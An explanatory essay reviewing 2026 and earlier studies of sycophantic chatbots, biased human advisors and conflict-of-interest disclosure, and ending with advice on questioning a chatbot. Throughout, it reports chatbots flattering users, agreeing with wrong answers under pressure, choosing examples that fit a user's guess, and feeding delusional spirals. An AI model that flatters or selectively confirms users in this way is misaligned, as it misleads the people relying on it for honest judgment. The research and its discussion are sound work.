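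These figures compare an agreeable chatbot with a critical one. In the live experiment, the researchers told the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable." Participants rated how right they had been at about 5.2 after talking to the agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after the critical one. If people who had talked to nobody would also have given themselves 5.2, the critical chatbot would account for the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

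It is also unclear which group in the live experiment was closer to the truth, because the researchers looked for conflicts in which a reasonable person could side with either party. Each chatbot would have given the same verdict whatever the user had done, so both verdicts had a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't have changed anyone's mind. The imagined disputes are better evidence of a mistake, at least for anyone who accepts the forum's judgment.

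The agreeable chatbot may have influenced people partly by rarely mentioning the other person's point of view. It raised that view in fewer than 10% of its replies in the live chats, much less often than the critical chatbot did.

### Examples chosen to fit a guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how a one-sided choice of true examples can mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. The study used a version of a 1960 puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players see the numbers 2-4-6 and use further examples to work out the rule that produced them. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two," but in this version the rule was that all three numbers are even.

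Suppose a player thinks these two rules are equally likely and that the numbers go no higher than 20. There are 1,000 ways to write three even numbers in that range, allowing repeats, and only 8 of them go up by two. If she sees 8-10-12 and believes the chatbot drew it at random from the examples that obey the true rule, she should consider it 125 times as probable under her narrow rule (1/8) as under the broad one (1/1,000). Her belief in the narrow rule should therefore rise from 50% to about 99%.

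But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fits her guess, she would have seen an example like that whichever rule was true. The likelihood ratio is 1, so she should still be at 50%. Her mistake is about how the chatbot chose the example, since her logic is sound and it told her nothing false.

Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If people state guesses in proportion to how much they believe them, and each then gets an example that fits their own guess, the average belief in each rule does not change, but each person grows surer. With 100 such players, about 50 would become nearly certain of the right rule and about 50 of the wrong one.

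In a test of this idea, 557 people saw 2-4-6 and then two more examples from a chatbot built on GPT-5.1. After each example, they made a guess and rated how likely it was to be right, from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
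| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| However it liked (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The experiment detected no difference in effect between the default chatbot and one told to confirm the guess. Random examples helped much more. Most people who got them still didn't find the rule, but they were rightly less confident. Examples chosen to contradict the guess helped less than random ones, perhaps because a sequence such as 2-8-14 breaks "going up by two" but still suggests equal steps.

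In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about examples, and 11.8% of participants found the rule. This gives no sign that praise made the default behavior any worse. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the default chatbot may have treated a participant's guess as a request to check that guess, and looked for examples that fit. If so, it may not have chosen its examples to flatter anyone.

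The puzzle is abstract and the stakes were low, but examples could mislead the woman with the bakery in the same way if she asked a chatbot for small bakeries that have done well near railway stations.

### Decisions that moved the other way

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covered a much wider range of problems. About 1,500 Americans each faced 10 of 30 decisions that economists often study, most of them with real money at stake. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a safe account and a stock fund, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, or first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one with extra instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning. Every participant made some decisions in each of these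 three ways.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the arguments it raised supported that leaning. It was more agreeable than disagreeable in all 30 tasks.

Without a chatbot, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After people used the ordinary chatbot, the gap was about 0.81, as each group had moved roughly 0.11 standard deviations toward the other. The gap shrank measurably in 10 tasks. It grew in only one, which asked what people would pay for two bags of coffee, and that result was borderline.

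Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push the two groups further apart. Some expected the opposite because they thought obvious flattery would backfire, but the chatbot with extra instructions to be supportive left the gap about where it was without any chatbot. So more sycophancy did push people toward their leanings, but something else about the ordinary chatbot pushed them harder the other way.

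Conlon and Schwardmann think the other force is information. A person who leans toward an option has usually thought of the arguments for it already. Suppose the chatbot gives the woman five arguments for opening her bakery and three against. If she had already thought of four of the five but only one of the three, she hears one new argument in favor and two against, so advice slanted toward her view can still move her away from it.

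She may also discount what sounds like encouragement and give more weight to objections, as she should under the formula for a pleasing advisor. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from this.

Moving away from a first leaning isn't always an improvement, since the leaning may have been right. But on the tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. They also felt more certain that they had made the best decision. The more sycophantic chatbot tended to reduce errors by less, and it raised certainty by more. This looks like a mild version of what happened in the number puzzle.

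### Do users want to hear more agreement?

If people trust a chatbot more for agreeing with them, competition will reward the agreeable ones. In the experiments on quarrels, participants rated the agreeable chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical one's, and said they would be about 13% more likely to come back. They also rated it more capable and more honest. Participants called the agreeable chatbot objective or unbiased about as often (7%) as the critical one (8%).

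The alternative was again a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, offered a more balanced choice. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with agreeable, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, unlabelled and in random order, and then pick one to continue with. Just under 55% picked the agreeable version, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version were more likely to call its advice objective.

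*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compares four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. All four scored 53% or 54% on a general knowledge test, so the instructions hardly changed the model's competence.

The versions differed a great deal when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The table gives their accuracy at the end of those exchanges.

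| Version | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Default | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four chatbot versions. On a five-point scale, people rated the objective version 3.7 for respect and the strongly sycophantic one 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the objective version than with any other, and trusted it less than the default (3.7 against 4.3). But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust.

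These participants were discussing matters of opinion and never saw how the versions did on the factual test, so they weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers over right ones. Jones and colleagues' students, by contrast, relied less on a bad chatbot once they had learned the right answers. Naveed and Fain also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. People might have liked that version more if it had been as warm as the others without becoming less firm.

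Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and if anything were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also report that in an experiment by Sun and Wang (2026) on attitudes to self-driving cars, a chatbot that agreed with people gained trust if it didn't flatter them.

These findings make sense if ordinary chatbots already agree about as much as most people like. Users rate a chatbot lower when it agrees less than usual, but don't rate it higher when it agrees more. Developers would then have little reason to make their products more sycophantic, and some reason not to make them much less so. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their 30 tasks to 54 other models from eight companies, and found that the average model favored the user's leaning about as much as their ordinary chatbot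 did. They saw no clear rise in this tendency over time.

### Why do the results differ?

One reason is that Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot with a critical one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no chatbot. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one, and they might well have concluded that sycophancy polarizes. Both findings can be true, because an agreeable chatbot can be worse than a more candid one and still better than none.

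Ibrahim and colleagues' longest experiment supports this explanation. They assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about plans that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. For the neutral version, an AI model removed anything affirming in a second pass.

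People who used the agreeable chatbot felt surer of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not detectably surer than those who used the neutral one. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, users of the agreeable version didn't blame the other person in a conflict more than users of the neutral one did. So some of the difference in the earlier experiments on quarrels probably came from criticism lowering people's confidence.

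This doesn't rule out harm from the agreeable chatbot. If people hear neutral replies as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found, both the neutral and agreeable versions may have made users surer than they would have been alone. To find out, researchers would need to compare how people judge a real quarrel after talking to an ordinary chatbot with how they judge one after talking to nobody.

The three-week study did find a different drawback. People who used the agreeable version ended up almost as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that friends seemed less satisfying by comparison because users felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot. The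 difference is small, and satisfaction wasn't one of the study's main measures.

A second possible reason is that some researchers tested chatbots with their default behavior, while others instructed them to be sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's results fit this explanation, since the default chatbot weakened people's leanings and the one instructed to be sycophantic didn't. They describe a similar pattern in a 2025 study of political attitudes by Rathje and colleagues, where standard models had no effect but models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did.

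But the difference between default and instructed behavior varies. In the number puzzle, the default chatbot was as bad as one told to confirm the guess. In the live chats about real quarrels, the agreeable chatbot was told to take the user's side, but GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations without that instruction, endorsed the user's actions at similar rates. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be moderately slanted about a tax estimate and very slanted about a quarrel. Newer models also differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't, so results for one model's default behavior may not hold for another's.

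The studies also measured different outcomes, so perhaps agreement changes what people say about themselves and their advisors but has little effect on what they do. The donation experiment fits this idea. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations each. Yet they planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human advisor and £30.40 after no advice. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a drop of several pounds.

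This explanation is weaker than it looks, because agreeable chatbots didn't always change attitudes and sometimes did change behavior. Naveed and Fain's participants changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions, whichever version of the chatbot they talked to. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot didn't make people more confident in the direction they had been leaning, so their stated beliefs showed no more sign of polarization than their choices did. In the number puzzle, the chatbot's choice of examples affected whether people solved it. The apology messages were also a kind of behavior, though participants wrote them for an imagined dispute and never sent them.

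The remaining difference is between a personal conflict and a defined task. Moral content alone doesn't seem to matter. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and tasks that depend on taste. But none of their tasks asked people to judge something they had already done to someone they knew.

It probably matters more whether the chatbot can tell the user something she doesn't already know. It can work out the answer to a tax problem from the full description, or point out an investment risk she has overlooked. The number puzzle was also a well-defined task with a right answer, but there the chatbot could give participants only examples, and it chose ones that matched what they already thought. In a quarrel it has only the user's account, so unless it asks about the other side or imagines it, it repeats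 her own story with approval added. The same chatbot could be fairly helpful if the woman asks how much rent a small bakery can afford, but almost no help if she asks whether she was right to fall out with her friend over the bakery.

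## Does knowing about an advisor's bias protect you?

Someone who knows which way her advisor leans can try to correct for it, but knowing the direction isn't enough if the size of the bias varies. If a bathroom scale always reads two pounds too heavy, she can subtract two pounds, but if the error changes every morning, she can't work out her weight from knowing only that the scale reads heavy.

*Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (Birnbaum and Stegner, 1979) tested how people make such corrections by asking 121 students to judge the value of imaginary used cars. For most cars, the students saw an estimate from someone who had inspected the car, often alongside its "blue book" value, the standard price for its make, year and mileage. The inspector was an expert mechanic, a person with some training or an ordinary driver, and was either a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or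 independent.

The students corrected for bias in the right direction. When they judged a fair price, they treated a $500 estimate as if it were about $459 if it came from the seller's friend, and about $538 if it came from the buyer's friend. They then averaged the corrected figure with the blue book value. They gave an independent expert's estimate about four times as much weight as the blue book value, but gave less than three times as much to an estimate from an expert who was friends with the buyer or seller.

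Because the students gave experts more weight, an expert's bias made more difference. Suppose the blue book value is $450 and the inspector says $700. In Birnbaum and Stegner's fitted model, the fair price is about $592 if an expert inspector is the seller's friend and $645 if he is the buyer's friend. If the inspector is an ordinary driver, the prices are $532 and $560, a gap about half as large.

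The cars were imaginary, so nobody can say whether a correction of about $40 was enough. The students were biased too. In a later experiment, they gave more weight to the lower of two estimates when they took the buyer's side, and to the higher one when they took the seller's. A woman who has already picked out her ovens may correct for her friend's optimism and still lean toward the more hopeful of two forecasts.

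### Investors and conflicted analysts

Birnbaum and Stegner told the students whose side each inspector was on, but investors usually have to find this out for themselves. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) studied how investors responded to analysts' recommendations for stocks on the New York Stock Exchange between 1993 and 2002. Only 4.5% of recommendations were negative, so a sensible investor would have read "buy" as something like "hold," and "hold" as a hint to sell. Analysts had an extra reason to be optimistic if their bank was helping the company sell its shares.

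Large traders, who are mostly institutions, read the recommendations this way. They sold after a "hold," didn't react to a "buy," and bought only after a "strong buy" from an analyst whose bank had no such tie. Small traders, who are mostly individuals, bought after a "buy" and did nothing after a "hold." They responded as strongly to analysts with a tie as to those without one. An investor who followed the recommendations literally would have lost money, and would have lost more by following analysts with a tie.

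Small traders may not have known which analysts had ties, since finding out takes some effort. But Malmendier and Shanthikumar argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because anyone could have noticed that analysts hardly ever said "sell." Small traders also gave no special credit to analysts at firms that never helped companies sell shares, even though these analysts were easy to recognize and the least optimistic.

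The exchange's data include the size of each trade but not who made it, so the split between institutions and individuals is approximate. *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?* also reports that both large and small traders react to analysts, and that large traders respond more to the information an analyst conveys, such as the size of a forecast change. That fits with institutions reading recommendations more carefully, though it doesn't show why.

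### When the advisor admits the conflict

Regulators often try to help clients by making advisors disclose their conflicts of interest. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue that disclosure can make matters worse, because clients still discount the advice too little and advisors exaggerate more once they have disclosed. Cain reports detailed results in his dissertation of the same title.

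In the main experiment, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. The clients saw each jar from about three feet away for ten seconds. Their advisors could examine it closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Clients earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisors also earned more when their client was accurate, while the others earned more when their client guessed too high. Half of the clients whose advisors earned more from high guesses read a note in large type explaining how their advisor was paid.

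| Average | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, client not told | Advisor gains from high guesses, client told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
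| Advisor's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00 and the clients' estimates by only $1.33, so clients discounted much of the extra exaggeration. But their errors grew by about 30%, and they seem to have earned less, although the difference was just short of statistical significance.

These results are harder to interpret because the jars held $18.16 on average, almost exactly the clients' average guess after disclosure. Clients who knew about the conflict still did worse because each had to decide how much to discount the advice, which made their guesses more scattered. The advisors' honest estimates were also too low, so some of their exaggeration happened to bring the advice closer to the truth. When Cain measured clients' errors against honest advisors' private estimates instead of the real values, disclosure still made the errors larger.

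Cain and his colleagues then repeated the experiment with 261 participants and four houses, whose prices people judged more accurately. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each advisor kept the same client for all four and wrote out any disclosure by hand. The average advice was about $204,000 from advisors who gained from accuracy, $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who had disclosed one. This time clients significantly discounted advice from advisors who disclosed a conflict, but Cain reports effects on earnings similar to those in the earlier experiment.

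Cain and his colleagues give two reasons why advisors might exaggerate more after disclosing. An advisor who expects his client to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate. He may also feel less guilty about misleading a client who has been warned. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Clients may discount biased advice too little because a number is hard to ignore once they have heard it. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, he and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. Before answering, the students saw a figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low, and others read that it was random. The students' answers moved strongly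 toward the figure they saw, whether it was high or low, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

### Following advice you don't trust

A client may recognize that advice is bad and follow it anyway. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 people on the streets of Pittsburgh and paired them as advisors and clients. The client chose between two dice games with different prizes, such as gift cards and candy bars. Game A was plainly better, and 98% of people in a separate trial preferred it. In two of the three conditions, the advisor could play a game only if the client chose B. Some of these advisors had to disclose this in a written statement that ended, "it is in my interest that you choose die B."

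When advisors hid their interest, 42% of clients chose B, compared with 76% when advisors disclosed it. Advisors recommended B slightly more often after disclosing, but that doesn't explain the increase. Among clients whose advisor recommended B, 53% followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted their advisors less, but also felt more pressure to help them and more discomfort about refusing.

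Kindness may explain some of this. By choosing B, the client gave up a chance at slightly better prizes but let a stranger win something too. A generous person might consider that fair, though a patient deciding on surgery has much more to lose. The clients also reported discomfort, however, and further experiments by Sah and colleagues found that clients felt less pressure if they could decide in private or change their minds later.

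*Insinuation Anxiety*, by the same researchers, describes another pressure to follow the advice. A client who has just heard about an advisor's conflict of interest may worry that rejecting the advice will sound like an accusation of bias. This worry arises even when the law requires the disclosure, but weakens when someone other than the advisor reveals the conflict.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make an advisor more persuasive. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018) found that readers could take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect was weaker when readers stopped to think about the disclosure.

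Disclosure had better results in other experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisors could build a reputation and clients got feedback. Church and Kuang found that it helped when clients could punish advisors for bad advice. Sah found that it could make advisors more careful in medical settings, where professional norms put the patient first.

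Cain and Banker object that advisors in these experiments often told obvious lies. Koch and Schmidt's advisors knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many gave figures outside it, so a client who later learned the true value could see that her advisor had lied. In the coin-jar experiment, by contrast, an advisor who said $25 might have believed it. Cain and Banker argue that doctors with conflicts of interest are usually like the coin-jar advisors, because they are often unsure what is best for a patient and may sincerely favor the treatment that pays them.

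Cain is defending his own experiments here, but his explanation is plausible and doesn't require either set of results to be wrong. Disclosure could help when the client will soon be able to catch a false statement, but may do little good when the advisor can always say he meant well. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment in which advisors had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still worsen the problem, and that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

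### A client who reasons perfectly

Clients in these experiments may have been too polite or too careless to make the right correction. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead studied a client who always follows Bayes' rule. They wanted to explain why long conversations with chatbots have convinced some people of outlandish things, such as that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. One group has documented almost 300 such cases.

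Their model has two possible answers, one true and one false, and each round of the conversation has four steps.

1. The client voices a view, choosing it at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure of something, she asserts it 70% of the time and denies it 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence. Each one independently favors the true answer with probability 0.6 and the false answer with probability 0.4.
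3. With probability *s*, its pleasing rate, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The client updates her belief, and the next round begins.

A chatbot that can invent facts can always support the client's view, but one that reports only true facts can do so only if at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 pleasing rates between 0 and 1. They started the client at 50% confidence and counted how often she ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

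They began with a naive client, who believes that the chatbot always picks its evidence at random. Each report changes her odds by a factor of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false answer once she has heard 12 more reports for it than against it, because 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130. The rates in the table come from applying the model's rules to a conversation with no length limit, so the rates for 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

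| Pleasing rate | Chatbot can invent facts | Chatbot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% |

Even an impartial chatbot occasionally misleads her, because most of the evidence may point the wrong way for a while by chance. A flattering one is much more dangerous because her belief and its reports reinforce each other. If an early report moves her toward the false answer, she states that answer more often, and the chatbot gives her more support for it. In the simulations, even a pleasing rate of 0.1 made false certainty significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

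Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the client had said. This chatbot, too, made false certainty more common, but a flattering chatbot that invented facts equally often harmed the naive client more at every rate they tested.

Based on a 2025 test, they suggest that current chatbots have pleasing rates of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but they offer this only as an order of magnitude. The newer test of 14 models described earlier found lower rates of unwarranted agreement, though it didn't measure quite the same thing.

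### Warning the client

An informed client knows every rule except the chatbot's pleasing rate. At first she considers all rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, and she revises her estimate after each reply. Chandra and colleagues found that she became falsely certain much less often than the naive client. When the chatbot could invent facts, this risk was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot only at pleasing rates from 0.1 to 0.5. The risk declined from 0.6 upward because she soon noticed that the chatbot kept agreeing with her and stopped relying on it.

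Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped the naive client but left the informed client worse off than when the chatbot could make things up. The danger was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot at every pleasing rate of 0.2 or above. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is harder to detect when the chatbot selects truths.

In the model, a chatbot that always flatters and can invent facts never contradicts the client. If it can report only true facts, it has to contradict her 16% of the time when she voices the true answer and 36% of the time when she voices the false one. If she voices each answer equally often, she needs about five replies to gather 20-to-1 evidence that the inventing chatbot isn't impartial, but about 24 for the one that selects true facts.

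Another, less sinister reason is that a client can learn more from a chatbot that selects true facts than from one that invents support. If she discovers that a chatbot always invents support, she will ignore it and stay near 50%. If it selects true facts, she should keep listening. Its agreement should multiply her odds by 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3. Its contradiction should divide them by 2.25, because it contradicts her only when both pieces of evidence are against her. She will therefore become confident more often, and occasionally she will be confident of the wrong answer. A higher rate of false certainty doesn't by itself make this chatbot the worse advisor.

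### How wrong can an informed client be?

The claim that "even ideal Bayesians" are vulnerable covers two different clients. The naive client reasons perfectly from a false assumption, like someone who trusts a scale that reads two pounds heavy. A warning would give her information she lacks. The informed client already has that information, so she is a better test of whether a warning is enough. There is a limit to how often she can go badly wrong.

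Imagine 200 bakery owners who each start out 50% sure that their bakery will succeed. Of the 200 bakeries, 100 will succeed and 100 will fail. Suppose some owners later become 99% sure of success. If their model of the chatbot is correct, their confidence is justified, so at least 99 in every 100 of them must be right. Only 100 bakeries will succeed, so on average no more than about one of the 100 owners whose bakeries will fail can ever become 99% sure.

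The exact limit is 1 in 99, however long the conversation lasts and whatever the chatbot says. It applies to the average over all the pleasing rates the client thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was, so the chance could be higher at some rates if it is lower at others. The limit also depends on her initial belief. If she starts out 80% sure of the false answer, her odds on it are 4 to 1, and the limit rises to 4 in 99.

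A client who correctly trusts an impartial chatbot has a 0.8% chance of false certainty in an endless conversation. Because the average limit is 1%, flattery can't add much to that chance for an informed client who starts at even odds. The table's 31% and 50% rates are possible only because the naive client's model of the chatbot is wrong.

The paper's title makes the danger sound more general than this. Chandra and colleagues are more careful in the discussion, where they acknowledge that warning users and restricting the chatbot to true facts can in some cases leave only "small increases above the baseline of an always-impartial bot." They argue that small increases matter when so many people use chatbots, and quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. That is fair, although most users don't have long conversations about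 a single evenly balanced question, and an impartial chatbot would also mislead some of them.

They compare the informed client's position to Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow described in 2011. A prosecutor can raise the number of convictions even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor chooses evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants are guilty and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor commits to a test that flags all 20 guilty defendants and 20 of the 80 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 40, twice as many as with a perfect test. If the judge required 99% certainty, the prosecutor could flag at most about one innocent defendant in 400 and still get convictions.

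The limit on false certainty protects an informed client much less if she acts before she is nearly certain. The woman with the bakery might sign a lease once she is 75% sure it will succeed. If she starts at even odds and the bakery is going to fail, her chance of reaching 75% anyway can be as high as one in three. Even an impartial chatbot would bring her to 75% about 30% of the time if she kept asking, so most of that risk comes from acting on moderate confidence.

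The protection also disappears if she badly misjudges the chatbot. Suppose she is convinced that it flatters her 20% of the time, when in fact it always does and can invent facts. Each report supporting the false answer will then multiply her odds on it by 1.3 instead of 1.5, so it will take 18 more reports for that answer than against it to make her 99% sure, instead of 12. If she never revises her estimate of the chatbot, she still has about a 50% chance of ending up certain of something false. Transcripts show that two of the people whose cases Chandra and colleagues discuss came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, but their delusions kept getting worse anyway.

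## How should you question an advisor who may want to please you?

A client can't easily correct for flattery afterward, because she has to know how strong it was. Hiding which answer she hopes for is usually easier. An advisor who doesn't know her preference can't automatically agree with it, so a yes is as informative as a no. Most tests of this advice use chatbots, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question in thousands of separate conversations, but much of the advice applies to people too.

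### Ask before you say what you think

In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each question as a plain statement, as a belief ("I believe that...") and as a conviction ("I am convinced that..."). Two AI models graded replies from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to the questions scored close to zero, while replies to the statements scored much higher, with the highest scores for convictions.

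Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a plain question contains no opinion to agree with. But the researchers also had the models turn a user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the models to respond "without being sycophantic," even though the models had seen the original statement. Sycophancy fell further when a separate model rewrote the statement and passed on only the question. A user gets much the same benefit by asking her question before she gives her opinion.

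Merely phrasing your view as a question may not make a chatbot less sycophantic. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 relationship problems as statements, questions, commands and conditionals, and found that the grammatical form made no systematic difference to how sycophantic GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were. It mattered more whether the message assumed that the writer was right, as "Isn't this a great street for a bakery?" does. The study's automated scores often disagreed with human ones, so the evidence is weaker, but the point is plausible.

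Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how stating a preference affected agreement from 106 models, using 20 personal decisions such as what to name a cat. Adding "I've settled on Luna" to the question "Is Luna the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models.

Sounding unsure doesn't reliably stop an advisor from simply agreeing with you. Parikh found that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew more agreement than "Luna is the better choice, right?" in 103 models, but Dubois and colleagues found that agreement rose with the user's confidence. The results may differ because "maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, which is easy to accept. Many newer models agree less when a user adds "right?", but they still agree with a preference stated without it, so they aren't good at resisting pressure.

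The client should also ask for a judgment before she asks for help. *Pander Score* (2026) reports that all 18 models tested were more likely to accept a doubtful claim inside an instruction than in ordinary conversation. If the woman asks a chatbot to write a business plan for her bakery, it may write a good one without mentioning that the bakery is likely to fail. Users often want that, but she shouldn't take the plan as a sign that the chatbot approves of the idea.

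A human advisor remembers what she has told him, so she gets only one chance to ask him before he knows her view. The bakery friend already knows about the ovens, but she could still ask him which of two sites is better, as long as he doesn't know which one she prefers.

### Ask about both options

The wording of a question can make a yes more likely even when it doesn't express an opinion. Parikh's models agreed 48% of the time when the question was "Is Luna the better choice?" and 71% of the time when it was "Should I go with Luna?" Parikh asked about both names in each pair, so an average of 71% means the models approved both at least 42% of the time. So a yes to "Should I open a bakery?" is weak evidence unless the chatbot, in a separate conversation, says no to "Should I stay in my job?"

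Naming both options in the question lowered agreement to 31%, because models often said no to each. Parikh allowed only yes-or-no answers, so a model couldn't say that both names were fine. In ordinary use, the woman can ask for a comparison, including the best case for each option. One user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) now asks open questions "without any hint of preferred response."

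### Present the question as someone else's, without adding an opinion

Describing the plan as someone else's, another common suggestion, helps only a little if the question still includes that person's opinion. When Dubois and colleagues had models change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, sycophancy fell slightly, but by less than when they told the models not to be sycophantic.

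A third party's opinion may carry more weight than the user's. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) gave 14 open models factual questions alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points, while attributing it to another AI lowered accuracy less. The most harmful wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut accuracy from about 57% to 28%. Whether the user claimed to be an expert made little difference.

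So the woman should leave out the belief itself, as well as the fact that it is hers. She could describe a small bakery, give its rent, expected sales and number of nearby competitors, and ask for the probability that it will cover its costs by the end of its second year. She should do this in a fresh conversation with memory turned off, because a chatbot with access to her earlier messages may still connect the bakery to her.

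### Tell the story from the other side

A quarrel is hard to describe neutrally, because a user may slant her account without noticing. She can tell the chatbot the story twice, in separate conversations, once as herself and once as the other person. If the chatbot sides with the speaker both times, its verdict is not evidence of who was right.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, presented 1,000 Reddit disputes to language models from both sides. In one, a 15-year-old is angry with her mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the reversed version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. One model cleared both of them. DeepSeek's consumer app cleared both sides in 43% of disputes, compared with 82% through DeepSeek's developer interface.

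The consumer apps for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek were generally more sycophantic than the developer versions, which most researchers test. Published results may therefore understate the sycophancy ordinary users encounter, so testing the app itself is worthwhile.

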